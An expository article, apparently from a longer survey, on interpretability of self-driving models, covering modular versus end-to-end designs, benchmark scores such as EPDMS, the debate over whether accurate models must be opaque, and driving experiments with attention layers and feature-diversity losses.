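# Interpretability, performance and saliency explanations in driving models

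## How driving models work and what it means to explain them

A driving model is a learned system that takes data from a car's cameras and other sensors and outputs a detected scene, a planned path or commands to the steering and pedals. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the way such a model reaches its outputs. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, trace the first vision-based neural driving model to Dean Pomerleau's work in 1988. The cars that won the driving contests of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005 and 2007 instead used separate modules for sensing, forecasting, planning and control, and engineers could read each module's outputs. Deep learning then drew researchers back to neural networks, which learn from large quantities of recorded driving and are much harder to interpret.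 One common response is the saliency map, which shows how much each part of a camera image influenced the model's output.

People want explanations of driving models partly because nobody can list, and therefore test, every situation a car will meet. Even a long, clean test record can't establish what the model will do in the next unusual situation. Zablocki and colleagues describe explanation as a fallback for cases that testing doesn't cover.

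### One pedestrian, three designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h down a street with a delivery van parked on the right. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van. For a moment the car's cameras capture only a shoe under the van's bumper and the top of a head above its bonnet.

In a modular pipeline, a perception stage turns the images into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, 1 metre right of the lane, confidence 0.6". A prediction stage attaches likely futures to each object, for example a 70% chance that this person enters the lane within two seconds. A planning stage compares candidate trajectories (sequences of future positions for the car) and picks one, and a control stage converts it into brake pressure and steering angle. After a near miss, an engineer can read the record of what passed between the stages to find out whether the pedestrian was missing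 from the list, the prediction had her standing still, or the planner put too small a penalty on passing close to people.

That readability depends on a narrow interface. The planner receives only the list, not the image, so if the shoe and the head fall below the detector's threshold, that information is lost. Zablocki and colleagues point out that people chose these intermediate formats by hand, that nobody has shown them to be the best for driving, and that errors in one module spread to the next. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, grants that a modular system is easier for developers to debug but argues that its performance has a low ceiling, because information should flow without a bottleneck until the last decision.

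An end-to-end model removes the bottleneck by using one network, trained as a whole, to turn sensor data into a trajectory or a control command. An early example, NVIDIA's PilotNet of 2016, computed a steering angle from a front camera image. A person can inspect the input images and the output trajectory, but the millions of numbers between them have no labels. If the car brakes 18 metres from the van, an engineer cannot tell from the trajectory alone whether the shoe or the van's hazard lights triggered the braking. Elluswamy describes compressing roughly two billion tokens (units of input), from half a minute of video and other data, into two, the next steering and the next acceleration. He warns that a network could learn to brake for the wrong cause, such as tree branches shaking in the wind.

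Engineers can give such a network extra outputs. Tesla's also outputs vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and sentences about it, and Elluswamy calls these reasoning traces that help to produce the correct action. If the car parks too close to another vehicle, an engineer can check whether the reconstruction had the geometry wrong. These outputs are useful, but they are weaker evidence than the modular record. The planner in a pipeline works only from the list, so a missing entry explains a failure to brake. In a network with extra outputs, the box around the pedestrian and the trajectory may be computed separately from the same internal activity, so the network could produce a correct box and still plan a path straight through it. Finding out whether the trajectory depends on the box requires a counterfactual test, in which someone changes one thing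 and observes whether the output changes.

A vision-language-action model writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. For the street with the van, it might write that a pedestrian is emerging and that the car should slow down, then output a trajectory in which the car slows. This design offers the most of the three to an untrained passenger, who can compare the text with the street. But the text is still an output of the network, so the doubt about the extra box applies to it too.

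### Training and testing

Most driving models start with imitation learning. Engineers record human drivers and adjust the network until its trajectories match the recorded ones. The human braked at the parked van, so training pushes the network towards braking, but the recording doesn't show why the human braked. If vans with hazard lights and pedestrians stepping out often appear together in the data, a network that responds to the lights will match the human nearly as well as one that responds to the pedestrian.

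Another weakness is that a small error by the network puts the car in a position that the recordings of human drivers don't cover, which makes the next error more likely. Zablocki and colleagues, following earlier work by Doshi-Velez and Kim, argue that much of the need for explanation arises because the training objective is an imperfect substitute for driving, and prediction scores alone cannot show where the two differ.

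In reinforcement learning, the model acts, usually in a simulator, and training makes actions that led to reward more likely and actions that led to penalties less likely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as the inner loop of the company's training, in which a separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. According to Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the company upgraded its reinforcement learning stage to handle rare cases better. A readable reward, such as "minus 100 for a collision", does not make the resulting network any easier to interpret.

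Open-loop testing scores a plan against a recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In closed-loop testing, the plan moves the car and changes what happens next. Tesla runs closed-loop tests with a second network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's action. Elluswamy describes a clip in which older software passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. Engineers reran the clip with newer software and checked that the car left more room.

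The simplest open-loop measures are displacement errors, which *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), for instance, reports on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the planned and the recorded position, averaged over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. With planned positions p, recorded positions r and T steps:

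ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p_t − r_t‖  FDE = ‖p_T − r_T‖

A plan of eight points that drifts 25 centimetres further from the recording at each point has an ADE of 1.125 metres and an FDE of 2 metres. Neither metric measures the consequences of the error. If the human driver stopped one metre before a pedestrian, a plan that stops a metre earlier and a plan that stops touching the pedestrian have the same FDE.

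NAVSIM, a benchmark that Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to do better without a full simulator. A model plans the next four seconds as eight points, as *BrainWAM* (2026) describes, and the benchmark simulates the car along that path. *MORE* (2026) notes that in the first version other road users follow their recorded movements, so a pedestrian will not step back from a car that fails to brake. *DriveFuture* (2026) traces the score now used to judge neural planners to the Predictive Driver Model, a planner with readable rules that simulates candidate trajectories, scores each one and picks the best.

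Version 2 of the benchmark uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the score's nine parts and their official weights, and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) defines several of the newer parts.

| Part | What it checks | Role in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Collisions for which the car is responsible, with a softer penalty for static objects | Multiplier |
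| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | Whether the car's whole outline stays on drivable ground | Multiplier |
| Driving direction compliance (DDC) | Wrong-way driving | Multiplier |
| Traffic light compliance (TLC) | Traffic signal violations | Multiplier |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance gained along the route, relative to a safe upper bound | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Whether a collision stays far enough off in time at constant speed and heading | Weight 5 |
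| Lane keeping (LK) | Driving far from the lane's centre for too long, except at intersections | Weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | Ride comfort, including the motion just before the plan begins | Weight 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Abrupt changes in acceleration and jerk from one plan to the next | Weight 2 |

The parts combine as follows:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

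A plan might brake for the pedestrian, break no rule and keep its lane, but make only 60% of the possible progress and fail extended comfort because the previous plan had the car cruising. Its score would be (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 16 = 0.75, or 75 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the same plan hit the pedestrian, the first multiplier would be zero, which would make the whole score zero.

Two refinements to the score affect how to read published numbers. The first, described in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), is a filter that gives the model full marks on a part of the score if the human driver in the recording also violated it. For example, a model isn't penalized for crossing into the oncoming side to get round a van if the human driver did the same. The second is a two-stage version of the score. After the first plan, the model also plans from several pregenerated synthetic scenes.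 The scores from these scenes are averaged, with more weight on scenes closer to where the first plan ended, and the first score is multiplied by this average. If the plan above is followed by two such scenes, with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and scores 0.9 and 0.5, its score drops from 75 to 58.5. The benchmark's navtest split uses one stage and its navhard split uses two, so their results are not comparable.

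All these measures assess behaviour, so a model that brakes for the pedestrian gets the same score as one that brakes at the same moment for the hazard lights.

### What the deployed systems use in late 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven the most miles without anyone at the wheel, over 270 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo (2026). Its design sits between the pipeline and the single network. One encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, too slow for real-time control, contributes hints about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is otherwise clear. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. The parts exchange learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, and training signals run through the whole system. Waymo says the model also produces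 objects, their attributes and a road graph in readable form, which it uses to check trajectories in the car. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists "rationales" as an output.

The check is a separate layer that compares each proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Waymo presents this layer as its answer to the black-box problem. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar. Axios remarks that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company's head start. When the layer rejects a path, it can record which limit the path broke, but that record doesn't explain why the main model proposed the path. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based as well, so parts of the check may also need explaining.

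Tesla's system is closer to end-to-end. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software moved city driving to a single network, replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, according to the company's notes in Tesla North's *2024.15.15 Release Notes* (2024). Version 15 began to reach customers on November 21, 2026, and *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) quotes release notes that still use the phrase "end-to-end driving network". The new version has a display called Reality View, which Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, describes as a live reconstruction of the street that also marks where the car plans to turn or park. An owner therefore sees the scene and the planned maneuver, but not how one led to the other. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists robotaxis without a safety driver in six metropolitan areas in Texas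 and Florida, while customers' own cars still require an attentive human.

Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, has pursued a single-network approach to driving since its founding in 2017, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2025) that nothing about the car's choice of speed or lane is "hand-programmed". NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers with chips and software, publishes a family of vision-language-action models called Alpamayo.

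The labels make these companies' systems seem more different than they are. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo's fleet, too, now runs on a foundation model with end-to-end training, and that Tesla's network has extra outputs people can read. "End-to-end" can describe how engineers train a system or what passes between its parts, but only what passes between the parts directly affects what a person can read.

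### What counts as interpretable

Interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the person and the question. Zablocki and colleagues, following Doshi-Velez and Kortz, say an explanation should answer at least one of these questions: What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar cases get different decisions? In the example of the street with the van, the questions become whether the pedestrian caused the braking, whether the car would have braked for the van alone, and why it braked today but drove on yesterday.

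A model is interpretable to a person, for a given question, to the degree that the person can, in the time available, work out the correct answer from what the model exposes. Rerunning the model with the pedestrian erased does not count as working out the answer, because anyone can do that with any model, however opaque. It is an excellent way to check an explanation, but the result on its own covers only one altered case.

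An engineer can seek this understanding in a model that is readable by design, where the parts a person reads are the parts that do the computing, or use a separate method to explain a finished model. Most saliency maps are explanations of this second kind, called post hoc. An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering how the model behaves in general. "It braked because of the shoe under the bumper" is local. "It brakes for any visible part of a person within stopping distance" is global, and even a thousand local explanations consistent with it would not prove it. Both local and global explanations describe what produced a decision, but whether the decision was acceptable is a question of justification.

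Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Suppose the network brakes because of the hazard lights, but a saliency map highlights the pedestrian. The map is plausible, since a human would have braked for her, but it is unfaithful. A map that highlights the lights would be faithful, but it would look like a fault in the method. Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may choose and tune post hoc explanations to be persuasive, whereas explanations in a transparent system are faithful by design.

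### Two hard cases

A planner could be made of ten thousand rules in plain English, such as "if a pedestrian is within 1.5 metres of the lane and moving towards it, limit the speed to 20 km/h". The list of rules would be a complete and faithful description of the planner, and it would explain a single decision well. An engineer could see from a log which thirty rules applied at the van and which of them took precedence, and could read all thirty in a few minutes.

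The rules fail as an account of the whole planner. Reading all ten thousand once, at a minute each, takes about 167 hours. The difficulty lies in how they interact. They form almost fifty million pairs, which would take one person about four centuries of working time at the same pace. Zablocki and colleagues, following Gilpin and colleagues, note that an exhaustive description of a system can be incomprehensible, so they treat completeness and interpretability as separate. Real examples include Tesla's 300,000 lines of code and the collection of specialised modules in early self-driving cars, which Waymo now calls "modular spaghetti". The planner with ten thousand rules is therefore interpretable locally but barely interpretable globally. It still has an advantage over a neural network of any size, because any fragment a person picks out means something.

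In the second case, the planner has a single rule, which is to brake if the detector, a neural network, reports a pedestrian within stopping distance. The car hits a pedestrian, and the log shows that the rule did not apply because the detector had reported no pedestrian. This explanation is faithful and easy to follow, but people will ask why the detector reported no pedestrian when a head and a shoe were in view, and the log doesn't explain that.

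For any given question, a system is only as interpretable as the least readable step on the way to the answer, so it would be a mistake to average the two components and call this system "mostly readable". We can clearly answer questions about its planning but not about its detection. The readable component is still useful because an engineer can use it to work out which component to investigate. But it can make the whole system seem more open than it is, and the hidden component may contain the most important faults. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, cite evidence of a bias towards missing pedestrians who are children or have darker skin, which even a careful reading of the braking rule would not reveal. Modular pipelines with neural perception share this structure, so modular design does not by itself make a car's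 decisions interpretable from camera to brake.

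## The argument that better-performing models are harder to explain

A car may brake by a readable rule but depend on an unreadable detector. Many engineers expect that building the detector out of readable parts too would make the car drive worse. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) put this view about as strongly as anyone in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*: "high performance inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". By then PilotNet produced a trajectory instead of a steering angle. With one front camera, it could steer for an average of about 500 km on highways before a human had to take over.

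The argument behind such statements has four premises, though the fourth is really a conclusion from the others:

1. A network performs well because of features that it finds for itself in the data. A feature is a property of the input to which the network responds, such as an edge, a wheel or a wet road.
2. Those features have no short human description, because each is spread over many of the network's units (the numbers it computes between input and output) and many features share the same units.
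3. Forcing information through stages that people can name discards some of it.
4. So a readable model gives up performance.

### Learned features and shared units

To support the first premise, Bojarski and colleagues point to a highway bridge near their New Jersey office. They argue that hand-written rules could steer along the smooth stretch but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where road crews have repeatedly patched the surface. PilotNet also drove acceptably on a snow-covered road. Engineers spent decades trying to recognize objects with hand-written features, with little success.

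These comparisons are between learned networks and hand-written rules, but rules can be learned too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes CORELS, an algorithm that searches data for short lists of if-then rules. For predicting whether someone will be arrested again, it found a list of three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that takes more than 130 inputs. So the fact that learned networks outperform hand-written rules is not evidence that they outperform all readable models.

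The second premise has a worked-out mechanism. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data. In one experiment, the network was given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

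The cost is interference. Suppose feature i has strength x_i and an arrow W_i of length one, and the layer's activity is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by its strength. Measuring that activity along arrow i gives

reading_i = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (W_i · W_j)

In a pentagon, W_i · W_j is 0.31 for neighbouring arrows and −0.81 for the others. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and its neighbours read 0.31. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the feature that is present. But this fails if a pedestrian and hazard lights appear together and the arrow for "cyclist" lies between theirs. Their arrows add up to one that points in the "cyclist" direction, so after the subtraction the network detects a nonexistent cyclist and misses the pedestrian and the hazard lights.

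According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition therefore helps only when few features are active on any one input and the task tolerates some interference. A real layer has far more than two units, and the number of nearly perpendicular arrows that fit into it grows exponentially with the number of units, so the errors can be much smaller. But the network is still hard for a person to read, because each unit responds to several unrelated things and its value has no single meaning.

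The best objection is that this makes the units hard to read but doesn't necessarily make the features hard to describe. In the pentagon, every feature has one direction and a one-word name, so a reader only needs to find the directions. Researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders, added networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may require cleaner directions, while rare ones are the natural candidates for superposition. If that holds in driving models, "pedestrian" might be fairly easy to find and "pedestrian carrying a mattress" much harder. Elhage and colleagues also allow for useful features that no human would understand at first, and for those the second premise would be right even with a perfect tool for finding directions.

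### What a named stage discards

The PilotNet team avoided hand-made interfaces because, like Elluswamy at Tesla, they had concluded that such interfaces lose information that later stages need. Part of this is a theorem. If a detector computes a list L from an image X alone, then for the correct action A

I(A; L) ≤ I(A; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The list can never reveal more about the correct action than the image did.

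The inequality, however, allows the two sides to be equal. Every driving model discards nearly everything in the image, since a trajectory is only a handful of numbers. A named stage does harm only if it drops something the right action depends on, such as the shoe under the van's bumper, and an engineer who notices the omission can add an entry for partly hidden people. Discarding information can also help. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the drawback of readable models as a loss of expressivity, the range of functions that a model can fit, but notes that an overly expressive model might overfit. An interface with no entry for hazard lights, for example, would stop a planner from braking for them by mistake.

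Concept bottleneck models are image classifiers that must first score named concepts, such as "hooked beak", and then decide from those scores. *Clarity* (2026) compares several on photographs of birds and scenes. In many cases, the model with the best clarity score was not the most accurate. In the bird examples, the most accurate model activated many concepts that did not match human annotations. One possible reading is that training had turned the named slots into channels for unnamed information, so the labels were still readable but no longer described the information being passed. Anyone who widens an interface to recover performance has to check whether its labels are still accurate.

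### Rudin's objection and the set of good models

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth does not follow. They describe what a typical accurate network is like, and some other model might be just as accurate and easier to read. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, and backs this with an argument about the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. For a class of models F, an error measure L, the best model f* and a tolerance θ:

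R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in 11% or fewer. Rudin argues that finite data often permit a large and varied set, which probably includes a model that people can read. Searching the whole set is rarely practical, but according to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), the set may be large if many different methods perform about equally well on the same data. In the experiments where the set was large, accurate and interpretable models existed.

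Different algorithms often perform about equally well on tabular data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, their performance differed by at most 1%. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest why in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Outcomes such as whether someone will be arrested within two years depend partly on chance. A complicated model fits the chance events in its training data and then does worse on new data, so a careful analyst moves to a simpler class of models. The paper supports the claim that a larger share of the models in a simpler class is close to the best with results from 19 datasets and a proof for decision trees.

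This claim seems not to carry over to camera images. Rudin grants that the choice of algorithm affects performance in image and speech recognition. The columns of a table also have meanings before anyone trains a model ("age", "past arrests"), whereas a single pixel has none, so a short rule about pixels would explain nothing. Noise also gives the claim less support with images, because whether a head is visible above the van's bonnet is hardly a matter of chance.

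The pedestrian's next move, however, is partly a matter of chance, and two careful drivers would brake at slightly different moments. If noise makes it easier for readable models to match complex ones, they should do so more often in prediction and planning than in detection. This is an extrapolation, since Semenova and colleagues studied tabular data with yes-or-no labels. If it holds, it would make sense to feed a neural detector's output into a readable planner.

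For images, Rudin proposes the prototype network, which compares patches of a new image with patches from training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, made the first attempt to compute a Rashomon set for computer vision. Computing the full set was intractable, so they froze the prototypes and the backbone (the large network that turns an image into internal numbers) and let only the final weights vary. Across 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, they could compute this smaller set in under 20 minutes, then remove up to 100 prototypes at random without losing accuracy.

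Once a backbone has extracted the evidence from an image, many ways of weighing it perform almost equally well. This is useful for correcting a model, but the backbone does most of the visual processing and remains as hard to interpret as before. A person can learn that the network treated two patches as similar, but not why. Rudin's argument refutes the claim that better-performing models are inevitably harder to explain, since a few good counterexamples are enough to do so. It does not establish whether an equally accurate interpretable detector exists for street scenes at dusk.

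### Three claims in one

People who speak of "the trade-off" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Accurate models happen to be opaque | Tests of how well people understand many models of differing accuracy, all on one scale |
| Opacity causes accuracy | Experiments that change how entangled the features are while data, size and training stay the same |
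| Adding interpretability lowers accuracy | Matched models trained with and without a readability constraint, both well tuned, and proof that people understand the constrained one better |

The first could be true while the other two are false. Engineers select models for accuracy and hardly ever for readability, so the best models might be opaque even if readable ones could be just as accurate. The third could be true without the second. A constraint may lower accuracy only because it makes training harder, a difficulty that Rudin acknowledges, and better training methods could then recover the lost accuracy.

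### Do people understand accurate vision models less well?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) was the largest early test of the first claim. The study sampled 84 units from each of nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

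With natural photographs as the explanation, people scored about 80% on every model, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%. With synthetic images, scores fell somewhat as the models' accuracy rose. The scores with natural photographs dropped sharply when the researchers drew the test images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the very top. People had learned what activates a unit most, which is only a small part of what it does.

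Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They reran it for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. The ranking of the two models reverses when their scores are measured from these baselines, so the 2023 scores cannot be used to compare models on one scale.

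In their replacement, sparse autoencoders find features, and people see what activates a feature, then either click where they expect it to appear in a new image or describe it in words. They tested six vision transformers, a common network design. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and four were foundation models, trained on broad data for many later uses. Among 377 participants, the median click scores (50 is chance) were 86 for the larger label-trained model and between 71 and 80 for the foundation models, which are more accurate on ImageNet. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score.

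Colin and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between interpretability and capability, because no correlation between interpretability and task performance was statistically significant. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, and the results are compatible with either no link or a fairly strong one. On classification and on segmentation (marking out the objects in a scene), all six correlations were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, and even −0.77 missed the usual threshold for significance. On a third task, grouping the parts of an object, the correlations were close to zero.

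In the same data, people understood a feature more easily when it responded to a small, definite region of the image, a property that correlated at 0.91 with the click scores. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages such local features, was among the most capable of the six models and scored nearly 80. This suggests that the training objective matters more to readability than accuracy does.

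Researchers have also studied whether accurate models use the same parts of an image as people. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps from 84 networks with data from games in which players marked the parts of a photograph they found most useful for recognizing the object. They scored agreement on a scale where 100% means as much agreement as people have with one another. DenseNet121 had the highest score, 38%. Agreement fell among networks more accurate than DenseNet121. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 85.8% of images correctly but scored 22%, no better than a network that classified only 63% correctly.

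*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks, 111 of which matched human accuracy. Agreement with humans rose with accuracy until models were near human-level accuracy. It peaked at a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, then dropped steeply. The two studies share authors and much of their human data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

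Both studies also rely on saliency maps accurately showing what a network used, which needs separate testing. A network that uses different regions from people is also not necessarily hard to understand. Colin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between overlap with human regions and their click scores, again with six models. The difference in regions is still a warning sign in a driving model. Linsley and colleagues list background textures and even printed labels among the cues that accurate networks exploit, and a driving model that relies on similar cues may fail when the background changes.

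### What happens when researchers change the model

Testing the second claim, that opacity causes accuracy, requires an intervention. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) made one in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a toy model like the pentagon. They raised or lowered superposition by adjusting a penalty on the network's weights (the strengths of its connections), while keeping the data the same. Among networks of equal width, those with more superposition had lower error. When superposition was low, the network ignored the rarer features, and its error depended on how often those features occurred. When superposition was high, the network represented every feature, and doubling the width roughly halved the error. Four families of open language models followed the high-superposition pattern.

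Superposition is the best support for the claim that better-performing models are harder to explain, but it also shows that the claim needs correcting. Performance improves because the network packs in more features, and unreadable units are a side effect. If the network could get the same capacity another way, making its units readable would not reduce performance. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks with a simple penalty, but this increased error, and they expect a large loss in real networks with a fixed number of units. They argue, however, that the scarce resource is computation, so a network with many more units, most of them idle on any given input, might keep its features separate for a similar amount of computing.

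Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested the third claim directly, though on small language models trained on Python code. They forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They measured interpretability as the number of connections in the smallest part of the network that could still do each of 20 simple tasks. One model needed only 9 connections to decide whether a piece of text in the code should close with a single or a double quotation mark, and the researchers could follow all of them. When sparse and ordinary networks had equal overall error, the parts needed for the tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks.

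At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser made the model more readable and less capable, as the fourth premise predicts. But when the researchers enlarged the network and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, it became both more readable and more capable. So whether making a model more readable makes it less capable depends on what is held constant. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, it is still hard to keep models this readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the training takes substantially more computation.

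In vision, Fel and colleagues made networks' saliency maps more like human ones without reducing accuracy. They added a training term that penalized differences between a network's map and the human one. For one vision transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy improved by 4%. This is evidence against a general rule that human-friendly constraints reduce performance. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because nobody tested whether people could predict the retrained network's behavior any better. Training a network to produce human-looking maps could make its explanations more plausible without making it easier to understand how the network works.

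How much performance a readable model gives up therefore depends partly on the available computing power, which is limited in a car. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run. A driving model has to produce a new plan many times a second on the vehicle's computer, so a readable network that must be much larger to match an opaque one's accuracy could be too slow to use on the road.

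## What interpretability has cost in driving experiments

Driving researchers have mostly tried less demanding changes than building a larger, sparser network: adding a layer, adding a term to the training objective, replacing a learned planner with a readable one, or inserting a sparse autoencoder into a trained network. For each change, at least one study has compared steering or driving performance with and without it.

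### An attention layer

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) started with a small network similar to the original PilotNet. The network reduces a camera image to a grid of 10 by 20 locations, with 64 numbers at each. They added a layer that gives each location a weight, with the 200 weights adding up to one, and multiplies the location's numbers by that weight. The rest of the network then computes the steering from the weighted numbers, so a location with a weight near zero can hardly affect the output. The weights can be drawn over the image as a heat map, which is part of the model's own computation rather than a post hoc explanation.

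The experiment used about 16 hours of Californian driving from three sources for training and testing. The fairest comparison is between the network with attention and an otherwise identical network without the attention layer. Without attention, the average steering error on test recordings was 2.58 degrees on the first source, 1.57 on the second and 4.15 on the third. With attention, at three settings of a penalty that spreads the attention weights more widely, the errors were 2.44 to 2.56, 1.18 to 1.25 and 4.15 to 4.19 degrees. The layer therefore reduced the error on the first two sources and raised it by at most 0.04 degrees on the third.

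This was an open-loop test of steering alone, on mostly highway driving in clear daylight, and it left out every frame in which the car was nearly stationary. A network could do well on it and still be very bad at braking for a pedestrian. Adding attention did not reduce performance on this test, but the test would miss many of the ways attention could make driving worse.

Kim and Canny tested the heat map by grouping its highlighted areas into blobs, blacking out the pixels of one blob at a time, and checking whether the steering prediction got worse. On two of the sources, blacking out 62% and 58% of the blobs did not make the prediction worse, so they removed those blobs from the map. They explain the extra blobs by arguing that an attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter. For example, it highlights foliage where road signs often stand, and later layers detect that there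 is no sign.

The masking step has weaknesses. A black patch is unlike anything in the training images, and a blob can seem irrelevant because another one contains the same information, as the left and right lane markings often do. Masking also requires an extra run of the network for every blob, so the more trustworthy map took extra computation, although the attention layer itself added almost no burden.

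### Training features to spread out

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, changed the training objective instead. A network's feature maps are grids that record how strongly each feature responds at each place in the image. The new term turns each map's activity into shares that add up to one, and scales down the maps that are weak on average. It then takes the largest share at each location (i, j) across all maps l:

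L_div = − Σ_{i,j} max_l ŝ^l_{ij}

If two equally active maps each respond at a single location, the sum is 1 when the locations are the same and 2 when they differ. The loss is lower when they differ (−2 rather than −1), so training pushes features to respond in different places.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added the term to TCP, an imitation-trained model with one front camera, and tested it closed-loop in the CARLA simulator. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for infractions. On the LAV test routes, the average score over five runs rose from 53.1 to 61.9. On the 100 secret routes of CARLA's public leaderboard, the score rose from 58.6 to 70.7, which put the model fourth of 31 entries. Infractions per kilometre changed as follows.

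| Infraction per km | LAV routes: TCP | LAV routes: with new term | Leaderboard: TCP | Leaderboard: with new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Red light | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stop sign | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leaving the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Car stuck | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

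Most infraction rates fell, but stop-sign infractions rose by half on the LAV routes. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to speed. Those routes mostly have the word "STOP" painted on the road, which is in the camera's view only briefly, and the unmodified model drove so hesitantly that it often met the stopping rule by accident.

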